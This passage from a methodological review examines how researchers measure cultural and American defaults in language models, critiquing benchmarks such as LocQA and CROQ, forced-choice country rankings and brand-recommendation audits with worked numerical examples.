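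Naous and Xu also blame tokenization. A model's vocabulary stores frequent strings as single tokens, so a common word like "makloube" may become one token that stands for both the dish and the adjective. Models did worst on place names that were a single token, especially ambiguous ones, and better on names split into several tokens. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies had the most trouble with one-token names.

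The evidence for tokenization as a separate cause is weaker. Names that fit in one token are also the most frequent strings, so they are the most likely to also be ordinary words. The models with different vocabulary sizes also differ in many other ways. By contrast, Naous and colleagues linked broader vocabulary coverage of a script to better results in *Camellia*. Both results could be true if more coverage helps up to a point, but nobody has tested this by changing the vocabulary alone.

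*Camellia* also shows that a gap in the local language does not always favour the West. On the same kind of extraction task, gaps were again mostly small in English and often larger in the Asian languages, but they usually favoured local entities. In Japanese, Qwen2.5 72B was 19 points better with Japanese entities than with Western ones, but in Vietnamese it was 14 points worse with Vietnamese entities than with Western ones.

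### How a linear correction can mislead

A regression that adjusts for the logarithm of frequency assumes that each tenfold increase has the same effect. If common strings and rare strings both cause trouble, this assumption can create a cultural gap where none exists. In the following invented data, accuracy depends only on how often the string occurs:

| Occurrences | Accuracy | Western entities | Arab entities |
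|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 50 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 85% | 50 | 25 |
| 10,000,000 | 60% | 0 | 25 |

Comparing the groups within each row correctly shows no difference between them, but a linear regression would find a Western advantage of 12.5 points at equal frequency and no effect of frequency. This is because the average accuracy is 85% for Western entities and 72.5% for Arab ones, while the average log frequency is the same for both groups and a straight line fitted to either group is flat.

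The tester should plot the results against frequency before choosing a correction, then either compare entities within frequency bands or fit a nonlinear curve. Bands don't help with ambiguous names, however, because a name's other meanings inflate its count.

One remedy is to read a sample of the occurrences. Suppose "makloube" occurs two million times, and a native speaker finds that 3 of 100 random occurrences refer to the dish. The best estimate is 60,000 mentions of the dish, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12,000 to 170,000. That is imprecise but far better than two million. The tester should also report results separately for names that have another meaning and names that don't.

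*LMEnt* (2025) offers a more thorough solution. Its index records which entity each mention refers to, using hyperlinks and software that works out what ambiguous names and pronouns refer to. The index covers 7 million entities, and the project includes small models trained on exactly the indexed text. But that text has only 3.6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what OLMo 2 was trained on.

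### Newer corpora and search tools

Fewer search tools are open to anyone repeating MEMOed today than in 2024. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) report that earlier indexes, including one that Li and colleagues used, have closed or require users to host them. They know of only one public index of a training corpus this large, infini-gram's. For stand-in counts, at least one alternative is the public search page released with *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which covers two training corpora and three collections of web pages from early 2025.

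Infini-gram finds only exact matches, so a search for "koshari" misses "koshary", and capitalizing a word or putting a quotation mark before it can change the result. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) searched for each phrase with and without a capital and with both kinds of apostrophe, then added the counts. It also warns that the edition of Dolma in the index only approximates OLMo 2's training data. The same mismatch can arise when a tester uses the index of one OLMo version to explain the output of another. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search engine that also finds similar phrases in an English corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

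An exactly matching passage may also be about an unrelated subject. OlmoTrace, a tool that links OLMo's answers to identical passages in the training text, matched part of an answer about psychological trauma to a passage on nicotine and caffeine because both contained the words "similar symptoms such as anxiety". Ruckdeschel and colleagues instead had a language model suggest related terms, searched for combinations of them, and ranked the documents by relevance. On average, the best document OlmoTrace found for a claim would have ranked only 85th in their results. Their case study covers a single answer, but it gives good reason to read the matching documents before treating them as the source of a cultural association.

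FineWeb-2 is the most promising stand-in for training text in languages other than English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that it contains over 3 trillion words in 1,868 language-script combinations. Its web pages run to mid-2024, so it should resemble the training text of recent models more closely than mC4 does. Recounting the CAMeL-2 entities in its Arabic portion would show how much the results depend on the corpus.

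*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami et al., 2026) used a language model to label 860,000 documents by culture and place. The documents came from CulturaX, an open collection derived partly from mC4. Among Arabic documents with cultural content and a location, the five most common countries were all Arab, led by Egypt (19%) and Saudi Arabia (11%), followed by Morocco, Iraq and Syria. A shortage of Arabic text about Arab countries relative to Western ones is therefore unlikely to explain why a model would favour Western entities in Arabic. The model might still have learned the preference from English text, where the United States was the most common location, at 18%. The location labels are fairly reliable, since human annotators mostly agreed on them. The annotators agreed much less on whether a document had cultural content and, if so, what kind.

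Even accurate counts may not predict what a model writes. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, asked 18 open models, including OLMo 3.1, to name figures such as the supreme sky god in ten mythologies. The models gave the right name 26% of the time, and 67% of the time when they could choose from ten names. A simple classifier using only the models' internal activations matched 79% of the names to the right mythology. The researchers conclude that models represent the culture internally but lose it when they answer.

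That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The classifier worked on sentences that already contained the name, and recognizing a name is easier than recalling it. Spelling alone identified the mythology 60% of the time. The wrong answers also varied widely between wordings of the same question, which doesn't suggest that models kept replacing Finnish or Egyptian gods with Zeus. Still, the models clearly recognized many names they failed to produce. If a dish is well documented in the corpus but missing from a model's answers, the tester should check whether the model can pick it from a list before concluding that it never learned the dish.

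## Asking questions that leave the country open

A tester can leave the country out of a question and see which country's answer the model gives. This requires only the model's text, so it also works for closed models. It is an alternative to counting dishes or names, which only works if the tester knows in advance which ones to look for.

Two benchmarks from April 2026 use questions that don't specify a country. LocQA's questions cover facts such as laws and emergency numbers, and models tend to give the American answer. CROQ's questions are about culture, and the model has to pick a place. Most answers name places associated with the prompt's language, but the rest name Japan more often than the United States.

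### How LocQA measures an American default

Mor-Lan and colleagues wrote 44 questions, such as when the fiscal year starts, what kind of electric plug households use and who was the first minister of defence. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated them into 12 languages and found the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of the language. The test has 20 such countries for Spanish, seven each for English and French, and only one each for Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese. In total there are 49 locales and 2,156 answers. (The United States, Canada and Switzerland each count twice, under two languages.)

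The translations had to stay as vague as the originals. In Hebrew, for example, the annotators used the general word for a parliament and avoided "Knesset", which would have revealed that the question was about Israel. The 32 models then received only the question, without instructions, and generated free-form answers.

Counting American answers is not enough, because other countries often share them. For each language, the bias score is therefore a difference:

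*B*(US) = observed share of American answers − expected share of American answers

The observed share is the fraction of questions where the model's response includes the American answer. The expected share is what that fraction would be if each response gave the correct answer for one of the language's countries, picked at random. The final score is an average that weights the 11 non-English languages equally, so Spanish, with 20 countries, counts as much as Hebrew, with one.

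The legal drinking age shows why the second term matters. It is 21 in the United States, so a model that replies "21" in Indonesian may be repeating the American rule or giving the Indonesian one, which is also 21. LocQA pairs Indonesian with two countries, Indonesia and Malaysia. If the right answer is 21 in both, the expected share for this question is 1, and the reply adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the bias. If it is 21 only in Indonesia, the expected share is 0.5 and the same reply adds 0.5, although it is correct for most people who would ask in Indonesian. The score is meaningful only as an average over many questions.

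On average, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%, so the bias was 0.24. Bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. With an expected share of 26%, the highest possible bias is 0.74.

The results by topic show how misleading the raw counts would be:

| Topic | Observed | Expected | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 41% | 10% | 0.30 |
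| Language | 69% | 46% | 0.23 |
| Holidays and calendar | 67% | 47% | 0.20 |
| Leisure and culture | 38% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Law | 59% | 54% | 0.05 |

American answers were more common for law than for state and country, but only because many countries have the same laws as the United States. The low score for leisure and culture warrants some caution because it is based on few questions, none of them about food, music or art. They ask whether the national football team has won the World Cup, how many children an average family has, and when people retire.

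### What counts as an American answer

Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the American answers into five kinds:

| Kind | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the American answer appears next to a correct local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, a model lists the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan |
| Selection: the model picks an answer that is valid in some of the language's countries and also in the United States | 8.7% | 911 as the emergency number, in Spanish |
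| Erasure: the American answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | The date of the American constitution, in French |
| Framing: the model explains the local answer by comparing it with the American one | 1.4% | A reply about Spanish verbs that brings in English verbs for comparison |
| Valid overlap: the American answer happens to be right locally | not stated | 21 as the drinking age, in Indonesian |

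If the five kinds add up to the observed 50%, valid overlap accounts for roughly 16%. Erasure does the most harm, since the user gets a wrong answer and no hint that another country's rule applies. Intrusion is much milder. For example, the Korean reply began by saying that the code depends on the user's location and put Korea first, which many users would find helpful. The bias of 0.24 is therefore a poor estimate of how often people receive American facts instead of facts about their own country.

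Intrusion also exposes a weakness in the formula. The observed share counts every answer in a response, but the expected share is calculated as if each response contained only one. Suppose 5 of a language's 20 countries share the American answer. One country picked at random gives that answer 25% of the time, but a list of three different countries includes it 60% of the time. A model that listed the rules of every country in the world would get the maximum score without defaulting to any country. The mismatch inflates scores most for instruction-tuned models, which list more answers than base models. A tester can avoid the problem by scoring only the first answer in each response, or by calculating the expected share for a list of the same length.

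Responses with no usable answer have the opposite effect, lowering a model's bias score. Overall, 18.2% of responses gave neither a correct answer for any of the language's countries nor the American one, ranging from 5% to 51% between models. Suppose a model asks "Which country do you mean?" half the time and gives the American answer to half of the remaining questions. American answers make up 25% of all its responses, so it scores about zero, like a model with no American default. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models with more usable answers had higher bias scores (a correlation of 0.80). When they recalculated the scores from usable answers only, the ranking of the models stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Asking which country the user means is arguably the best response to these questions, so it should be reported separately in the results.

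### Choosing the expected share

LocQA gives every country the same weight within a language. Weighting countries by their number of speakers is also reasonable, and it can reverse a result. For example, suppose a language is spoken by 80 million people in one country and 10 million in each of two others, and only the two small countries share the American answer. The expected share of American answers is 67% with equal weights and 20% with weights by speakers. A model that gives the American answer half the time then has a bias of −0.17 with equal weights and +0.30 with weights by speakers.

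The same choice affects how to read LocQA's other main result, about countries that share a language. Mor-Lan and colleagues divided each country's share of the matches in a model's answers by its share in the answer key, so a value above 1 means the model over-represents the country. In Spanish, models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

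Larger populations went with higher values (a correlation of 0.64). The best-fitting curve was logarithmic and explained 41% of the variation, compared with 14% for a straight line. A country with ten times as many speakers scored only 0.19 higher. Mor-Lan and colleagues see this as models favouring populous countries, which is right if every country deserves an equal share. But if shares should follow the number of speakers, a country ten times the size should come up ten times as often, and it is the large countries that models neglect. (Answers that several countries share pull all the values towards 1, so the true differences are probably larger than these.)

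To measure how well a product serves its users, a tester should weight countries by where those users live. Equal weights make more sense for testing whether small countries disappear from the answers. LocQA has only one country each for Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese, so the weights make no difference there, and a tester could check whether the American lean remains in those four languages alone.

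LocQA also can't detect a general preference for the West. A model that answered a question in Indonesian with Dutch law would get no penalty in the American bias score. In English, models under-represented Australia and New Zealand, which most definitions of the West include.

### CROQ: letting the model choose the place

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) counted every country that came up, not just the United States. Its benchmark, Culture-Related Open Questions (CROQ), has 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, from etiquette and folk tales to trade and public health. The researchers wrote the questions with help from GPT-5.1 and removed repetitions and accidental mentions of places. They then machine-translated the questions into 23 more languages, including Hausa, Assamese and Basque, and had the translations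 corrected.

A typical prompt reads "What values shape family life in region/place? Be brief. Choose yourself the place." A second model, GPT-4o mini, listed up to five countries or regions that each answer referred to.

Most often, the answer was about a country where the prompt's language is official. The table shows how often this happened, along with the number of mentions of Japan and the United States. These two counts exclude prompts in the country's own official language (Japanese for Japan and English for the United States).

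| Model | Country of the prompt's language | Japan | United States | No country identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 | 1,136 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 | 2,485 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 71% | 1,861 | 483 | 1,502 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 | 877 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 | 887 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 | 2,063 |
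| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 | 1,853 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 | 4,815 |

Japan led in five models and the United States in two, with a tie for Gemini. Several of these are small or older models, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the leading models of late 2026.

The rule for leaving out mentions affects the comparison between Japan and the United States. English prompts produced 2,893 mentions of Japan, by far the most in any language, and all of them count, while the 2,028 mentions of the United States in English do not. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, the totals are much closer. Each country leads in 11 of them, with 10,368 mentions for Japan and 8,782 for the United States. Even in English, though, models picked Japan about 40% more often than the United States.

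Answers can also favor one country among those that share a language. French is official in 29 countries, but France accounted for 78% of the mentions of French-speaking countries in answers to French prompts. A high figure in the first column therefore doesn't mean that users in Mali or Haiti get answers about where they live.

To describe how widely a model's answers range, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used two measures. Diversity is the number of different places that come up at least once. Normalized entropy measures how evenly the mentions are spread over those places:

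*H* = −Σ *p* log *p* ÷ log *n*

Here *p* is each place's share of the mentions and *n* is the number of places. The result is 1 if all places come up equally often and approaches 0 if one place dominates. Suppose one model names four countries 25 times each. Its diversity is 4 and its entropy is 1. Another model names one country 91 times and nine others once each, so its diversity is 10 and its entropy is 0.22. The second model covers more countries but mentions one far more than the rest, so both measures are needed to describe the results.

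English prompts had the highest average diversity, at 157 places, but their average entropy of 0.69 was slightly below Arabic's 0.71. In Amharic, the averages were 38 places and 0.13. Languages that make up more of Common Crawl generally had more diverse answers (a rank correlation of 0.84). Diversity was low in Amharic mostly because the answers were about Ethiopia or named no country. Many Amharic speakers would want an answer about Ethiopia, so higher diversity is not necessarily better in every language.

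### What Japan does to the word "Western"

Japan is rich, industrialized and democratic, but nearly every list in this field counts it as non-Western. A tester who sorted CROQ's answers into Western and non-Western would therefore find little sign of a Western preference. Excluding mentions in each country's own languages, Japan, India and China have about 21,100 mentions in total, compared with about 19,300 for the United States, France, Italy, Britain and Germany combined.

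That apparent balance is misleading, because Japan and the United States alone account for half the mentions of the 12 countries that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tabulate. An answer about Japan is no more local than one about the United States for someone who asks in Swahili about the role of neighbours. "Non-Western" is too broad a category to show whether a model's answers suit people outside the West, so it is better to report each country separately before grouping them.

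The result also doesn't fit a simple preference for wealth or advanced technology. Germany is rich and industrial too, but it has about a sixth as many mentions as Japan. Mentions seem to depend more on what each country is famous for. South Korea comes up rarely except in questions about media and entertainment, where it ranks third. Japan falls to third or fourth place for politics and history, and the United States overtakes it for geography and the economy.

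Corpus frequency may explain some of this, but the link is not obvious. Japanese makes up 5.2% of the Common Crawl snapshot the researchers used, slightly less than German or Russian. The amount people write about Japanese customs in English, Spanish or Chinese would matter more, but the study did not measure it. The researchers suspect later training, because the concentration on a few countries was stronger in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

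### A default or an interesting example?

The instruction to choose a place may itself favour Japan. A person who has to pick any country to illustrate tea customs or folk legends will probably look for a good example rather than pick the country they assume the listener lives in, and Japan has many well-known examples. A model that picks Japan may therefore still assume that an ordinary user is American.

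*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* provides some evidence that a model has no single default. The researchers asked models in English to infer a user's background without any clues. The models usually said they could not tell, but when they did name a country, it was usually the United States. One version of Qwen named it 94% of the time. When the same study had models read quantities from pictures, they mostly answered in metric units, which are not the American convention, but nearly always gave prices in dollars. An audit would therefore have found a strong American default if it used prices, but none if it used temperatures.

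Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tried another prompt format on three OLMo models, and the United States and Japan still came up often. But the new prompt included sample answers that began "I'll choose", so the model still had to select a country.

A better check would be to ask the same questions without the last instruction and see which country the answers fit. Giving the full prompt to speakers of each language would also help. If a quarter of them also chose Japan, the models' choices would look much less unusual. Until someone runs these checks, CROQ is good evidence about which countries models choose as examples, but weaker evidence about where they assume their users live.

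### Checking the automatic judge

Both benchmarks produce too many answers for people to read, so a language model scores them. The scoring model's errors can create an apparent bias or hide a real one.

LocQA's judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. It first marked which local answers meant the same as the American one, then listed the answers that each response presented as correct. It had to ignore answers that a response mentioned only to reject them, as in "unlike in the US". Mor-Lan and colleagues checked 80 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 92%. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. The sample also averages fewer than seven judgements per language, so the check could easily have missed poor performance in Hebrew alone.

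They also repeated the scoring with GPT-5 mini. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.99 for the American bias, 0.95 for the regional bias and 0.85 for framing. These correlations support the ranking of the models more than the level of the scores, because two judges that both counted too many American answers would still correlate almost perfectly.

For CROQ, the researchers read 264 answers, one per subject in each of English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque. They tried three instructions for the judge, and the best one identified the country correctly 98% of the time. They chose the instruction and measured its accuracy on the same answers, so that figure is probably a little too high. All four languages use the Latin alphabet, and nobody checked the judge in Amharic, Assamese or Hausa, where errors seem more likely.

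Even a good judge can distort the counts for countries that seldom come up. Suppose a judge misses 5% of the mentions of a country and wrongly reports the country in 5% of the other answers. If the true share is 30%, the measured share is 32%, which is a small error. If the true share is 2%, the measured share is 6.8%, more than three times the true share. A tester should therefore have native speakers check a separate sample of answers in every language, including answers in which the judge found no country, and report false alarms and misses separately.

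### Defaults in free writing

A model can also write as if one culture were the default, whatever country the text is about. *CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early study with the same lead researcher as MEMOed, tested GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B for this. The models completed sentences about a neighbour's food, clothes, music and other habits, 100 times per sentence for each of 110 nationalities and another 100 times with no nationality given.

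The researchers borrowed the idea of markedness from linguistics. In many pairs of categories, speakers treat one as normal and label only the other. The completions showed two signs of this. One was the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, as in "traditional Algerian cuisine". The other was an explanation in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)", which suggests the text is written for a reader who has never heard of the dish.

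GPT-4 used the first kind of marker in nearly all its answers about clothing in African-Islamic countries and most of Asia. Mistral used the two kinds combined least often for English-speaking, Nordic and Latin American countries. When the prompt named no nationality, the answers overlapped most with those for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries.

The low figure for Latin America means that the divide was not simply between the West and the rest. The prompt may also have encouraged the marking. Someone who mentions that a neighbour is Kazakh and then asks about clothes seems to want something Kazakh, and people do call the national dress of many countries traditional. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the idea. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) treats the output for an English prompt that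 names no country as the unmarked default, and measures how much more a system elaborates when the prompt names a culture.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, found that models mostly use American spelling and phrasing when a prompt doesn't specify a variety of English. Asking for British English shifts the output but doesn't always remove the American default. American forms were also more common in all six pretraining collections and all 21 later-training datasets they examined, so frequency in the training data is an obvious possible cause.

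These defaults can affect what people write themselves. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks off. Some people in each group, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with the Tab key. GPT-4o's instructions did not mention a country.

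The first festival the model suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi. The researchers cite both foods as signs of a Western bias, although sushi is Japanese. The suggestions became more Indian once the writer typed something Indian.

The Indian and American texts became more alike when participants wrote with suggestions. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. To see how much each group's writing had shifted, Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with suggestions in one country with unaided texts from the other. Suggestions brought the Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American texts, and the American texts 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian texts.

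A simple classifier also became less accurate at telling the two groups apart, falling from 90.6% to 83.5%. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, hardly better than the 55% it would have achieved by guessing "Indian" every time. The emails contain few references to food or festivals, so the suggestions must have changed the style as well. Corrected grammar is unlikely to be the main reason, because the errors flagged by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both groups.

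The evidence that people changed what they wrote about is much weaker. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 out of 24 Indians without suggestions and 5 out of 36 with them, which is almost the same share. Nobody chose sushi without suggestions, and three people did with them. Descriptions of Indian subjects did seem to lose detail. One text about Diwali written without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one written with them focused on family gatherings, gifts and happiness.

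It is harder to establish how far the style became American rather than generic. Texts also became more alike within each country, as one would expect if everyone accepts phrases from the same model. Indians took about 53% of their text from the suggestions and Americans 42%, which could explain part of the difference in how much their writing changed. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although the texts come from only 118 people. A third group, made up of Indian writers who get suggestions from a model adapted to Indian English, would help separate the effect of an American default from the effect of writing with any model.

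## Asking the model to rank places, people and products

An open question shows which country's foods or laws a model brings up, but not whether the model rates them above others. Some auditors therefore ask the model to judge which of two countries has smarter people, which running shoes to buy or whose lives to save. These judgements are easy to collect by the million and make striking maps, but they are hard to interpret.

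### From forced choices to a ranking

*The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026) maps the results of 20.3 million queries sent between March and May 2025 to GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. A typical query was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", with an instruction to give only a name and the warning "You have to pick one."

They used 311 such comparisons, on subjects from safety and business to bread, beauty and smell. The places compared were 197 countries, American and Brazilian states, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

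For some questions, the model always picked whichever country came first. The researchers therefore asked about every pair in both orders, which takes 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries to compare all the countries on one question. A country gains a point if the model picks it both times and loses a point if the model picks the other one both times. A split result or a refusal counts as zero. With three countries and made-up answers about bread, the scoring works like this:

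| Pair | Answer | Answer in reverse order | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| France or Japan | France | France | France +1, Japan −1 |
| France or Egypt | France | France | France +1, Egypt −1 |
| Japan or Egypt | Japan | Egypt | 0 each |

France ends up with 2 points, and Japan and Egypt with −1 each. With 197 countries, scores can range from 196 to −196.

The totals can hide contradictions. If France beat Japan, Japan beat Egypt and Egypt beat France, all three would score 0, as if the model had no preference. Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices were sometimes inconsistent in this way, so a country may not have beaten every country ranked below it.

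### Which places came out on top

The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* reports that ChatGPT generally favoured wealthier, Western regions, including when asked which country is safer. Parts of East Asia also did well. For "Where is smarter", ChatGPT placed every high-income country in the top group and most African countries at the bottom, with Chad last.

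The preference for rich places also appeared within countries. In Brazil, São Paulo ranked high for smartness, while the northern states of Amazonas and Maranhão ranked low. A preference for the West can't explain that difference, but wealth might. Wealth also predicted how closely models match a country's survey answers.

The published results for "where are people more beautiful" cover neighbourhoods in three cities. In all three, the model favoured areas with more white or affluent residents. The pattern held when the researchers asked where people were uglier, more ignorant or smellier. These negative questions check whether the model was simply picking the more familiar name, which would have put the same famous neighbourhoods at the top of both the flattering and the insulting lists.

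Other rankings don't follow wealth. Iran came first for poetry traditions and Costa Rica for "vibes", while Brazil and Nigeria did well for music. Kerche and colleagues explain the results with five types of bias:

| Bias | How it is supposed to work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Text that is easy to collect, mostly in English and from rich countries, dominates the training data | France has the best bread, while sub-Saharan Africa ranks low despite its own baking traditions |
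| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together | Rich countries are "smarter" |
| Averaging | The model reduces many sources to one familiar idea | Iran leads for poetry, probably because of poets like Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | The model repeats clichés | Costa Rica, known for the slogan "pura vida", has the best vibes |
| Proxy | Something measurable stands in for something vague | The United States and Israel rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit", probably because they have many start-ups and much venture capital |

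The researchers acknowledge that these are interpretations of maps, and the audit can't show which process produced a given answer. The types can also fit opposite results. Kerche and colleagues attribute Western Sahara's last place for musicians to a shortage of text, but also suggest that a few famous names can raise the ranking of a country with little text, such as Nigeria. A stricter test would be to predict the rankings in advance, for example by counting how often "smart" occurs near each nationality in the public training text of an OLMo model, and then ask that model the same questions.

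### When a ranking means little

A forced choice can turn near-indifference into a clear ranking. Kerche and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 0.1. This setting raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results. A model that would normally pick Norway over Sweden 60% of the time picks Norway 98% of the time at 0.1. The researchers report that repeated queries gave the same answer 97% of the time, but at this temperature even a weak preference can produce such agreement.

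Random answers would also produce a ranking. If the model chose at random between the two countries in every query, the highest of the 197 countries would typically score about 27 and the lowest about −27, but half of all pairs would end in a tie. In the audit, ties and refusals together made up only about 16% of the country comparisons, so the answers were far from random. The scores don't measure how strong the model's leanings were.

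A weak preference may stop affecting the model's answers once it has other information to use. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models almost always recommended established brands when products were otherwise identical. This dominance disappeared with any difference in quality, and the products' features explained 82% of the variation in the recommendations. A question like "Which country has better bread?" gives the model no such features to compare.

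OpenAI objected to the audit on similar grounds. In Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), a spokesperson said that forced choices and older models don't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't invalidate the result. When Kerche and colleagues asked the ordinary chatbot which country was the best in the world, it listed several criteria instead of naming a winner, and the countries it mentioned were all rich and mostly Western.

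Some of the questions also have factual answers. Some countries are safer than others, so ranking Iceland above Haiti for safety is not evidence of bias. Kerche and colleagues did not compare their rankings with real statistics and left that for later papers.

A tester could check a model's safety rankings using pairs of countries with clearly different murder rates. Suppose the richer country is safer in 100 pairs and the poorer one is safer in another 100. If the model is wrong in 5 of the first set and 40 of the second, it is overrating the safety of rich countries. If it makes equally many mistakes in both sets, its errors don't favour rich countries, however often it ranks them as safer overall. Some countries record crime more completely than others, so the tester also has to be careful with the statistics. There are no comparable statistics for beauty or vibes, so a consistent ranking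 on those is harder to defend as knowledge.

A ranking can pass this kind of check and still arguably show proxy bias. A model that ranked safety exactly by murder rates would pass the factual test, but Kerche and colleagues might still object that it had reduced safety to one number.

All the queries were in English, which limits the findings to English-speaking users. The language of a query can change which products a model recommends. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) asked ChatGPT for accounting software for freelancers, using internet connections in four countries. When the question was in Norwegian and sent from Oslo, ChatGPT named the Norwegian product Fiken in all six runs and never named a global brand. It named Fiken only once when asked in English from the same city, but named FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave every time. English questions from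 Istanbul and Tallinn produced no local products.

Location also influenced the answers. When Żatuchin asked in Turkish from Berlin, ChatGPT answered in Turkish but mostly recommended German products. For project management software, the answers named only global brands in every language, although some of the countries have their own suppliers. Żatuchin suggests that accounting software differs because accounting has to follow national rules. With six runs per condition and only two types of software, this is only a plausible guess. Żatuchin is also affiliated with Rankfor.AI, a company that may have a commercial interest in the subject.

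### Recommending brands, cities and universities

Asking for recommendations is closer to everyday use than forcing a comparison, and it lets the model name several options. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked 207 questions on each of ten topics. The questions represented nine types of user, such as people on a budget or concerned about the environment. They extracted the top five recommendations from each answer and assigned most of them to a region based on where the company was headquartered or the institution was located.

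For each type of user, they compared two regions with a log ratio:

log [(American recommendations + 0.5) ÷ (European recommendations + 0.5)]

The 0.5 prevents division by zero. With 40 American and 4 European recommendations, the ratio is 40.5 ÷ 4.5 = 9, and its logarithm is 2.2. The researchers averaged the logarithms over the nine types of user. The table converts some of these averages back into ratios, so 1 means equal numbers:

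| Comparison | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chains, US to Europe | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Universities, US to Europe | 12 | 8.6 | 13 |
| Cities for a weekend away, US to Europe | 47 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Laptops, US to Europe | 80 | 143 | 56 |
| Smartphones, US to Asia | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Rienecker and colleagues describe the Chinese model DeepSeek as more balanced than the two American models. This is true for weekend trips, where DeepSeek favoured Europe, but of the three models it most strongly preferred American universities to European ones.

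A ratio of 1 is a poor standard for some topics. Few well-known laptop brands are European, so a ratio of 143 mainly reflects who makes laptops. Rienecker and colleagues therefore also compared some results with outside rankings. The top ten in the 2025 QS university ranking had five European universities, four American and one Asian, while the models' top tens were mostly American. This suggests that the models list too many American universities, at least by that ranking's criteria.

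The comparison for weekend trips is much less convincing, because people seldom cross an ocean for a weekend. Nine of GPT-4o's ten most recommended cities were American, including Asheville and Portland, whereas none of the ten cities with the most international visitors are. The list probably reflects an assumption that the user was American, not a higher rating for Portland than for Bangkok. The same applies to phone companies. Gemini recommended Verizon in 88% of its answers, but the researchers ran the test in Sweden, in English, and Verizon's network is no use to someone who lives there. These results belong with the evidence on default countries.

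*UnWEIRDing LLM Entity Recommendations* (Kumar and Mhatre, 2025) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to name three examples of each of 44 kinds of entity, such as people, buildings and products. GPT-5 then assigned each example to a country, and the researchers rated the countries with the combined WEIRD score that Zhou and colleagues use. The average WEIRD percentage was 79.8% without special instructions and 52.5% when the prompt asked for demographically diverse examples and for reasoning about how to avoid bias. For products, it was 100% without special instructions and 90% with the most effective instructions.

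The drop of 27 points may overstate the effect of the instructions. Kumar and Mhatre ran every prompt three times and kept only the lowest score. If the runs scored 90%, 80% and 30%, the prompt's result would be 30%, although the average is 67%. An instruction that made the answers more varied would lower the result even if the average stayed the same. A high percentage also may not mean that the examples were Western, since a country like Japan gets credit for being educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

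Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, found that models linked global brands with positive attributes more often than they did local brands, and tended to suggest luxury gifts for people in high-income countries. Sentiment tests with swapped names look for the same kind of difference in rating. But a preference for global brands isn't the same as a preference for Western ones, since Samsung is a global brand and a small American soda maker is a local one.

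The origin of the model also matters. *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) put the same kinds of English questions to Chinese models and to a group it calls international:

| Brands | Mentioned by international models | Mentioned by Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 72.1% | 81.3% |
| Chinese | 31.2% | 96.8% |

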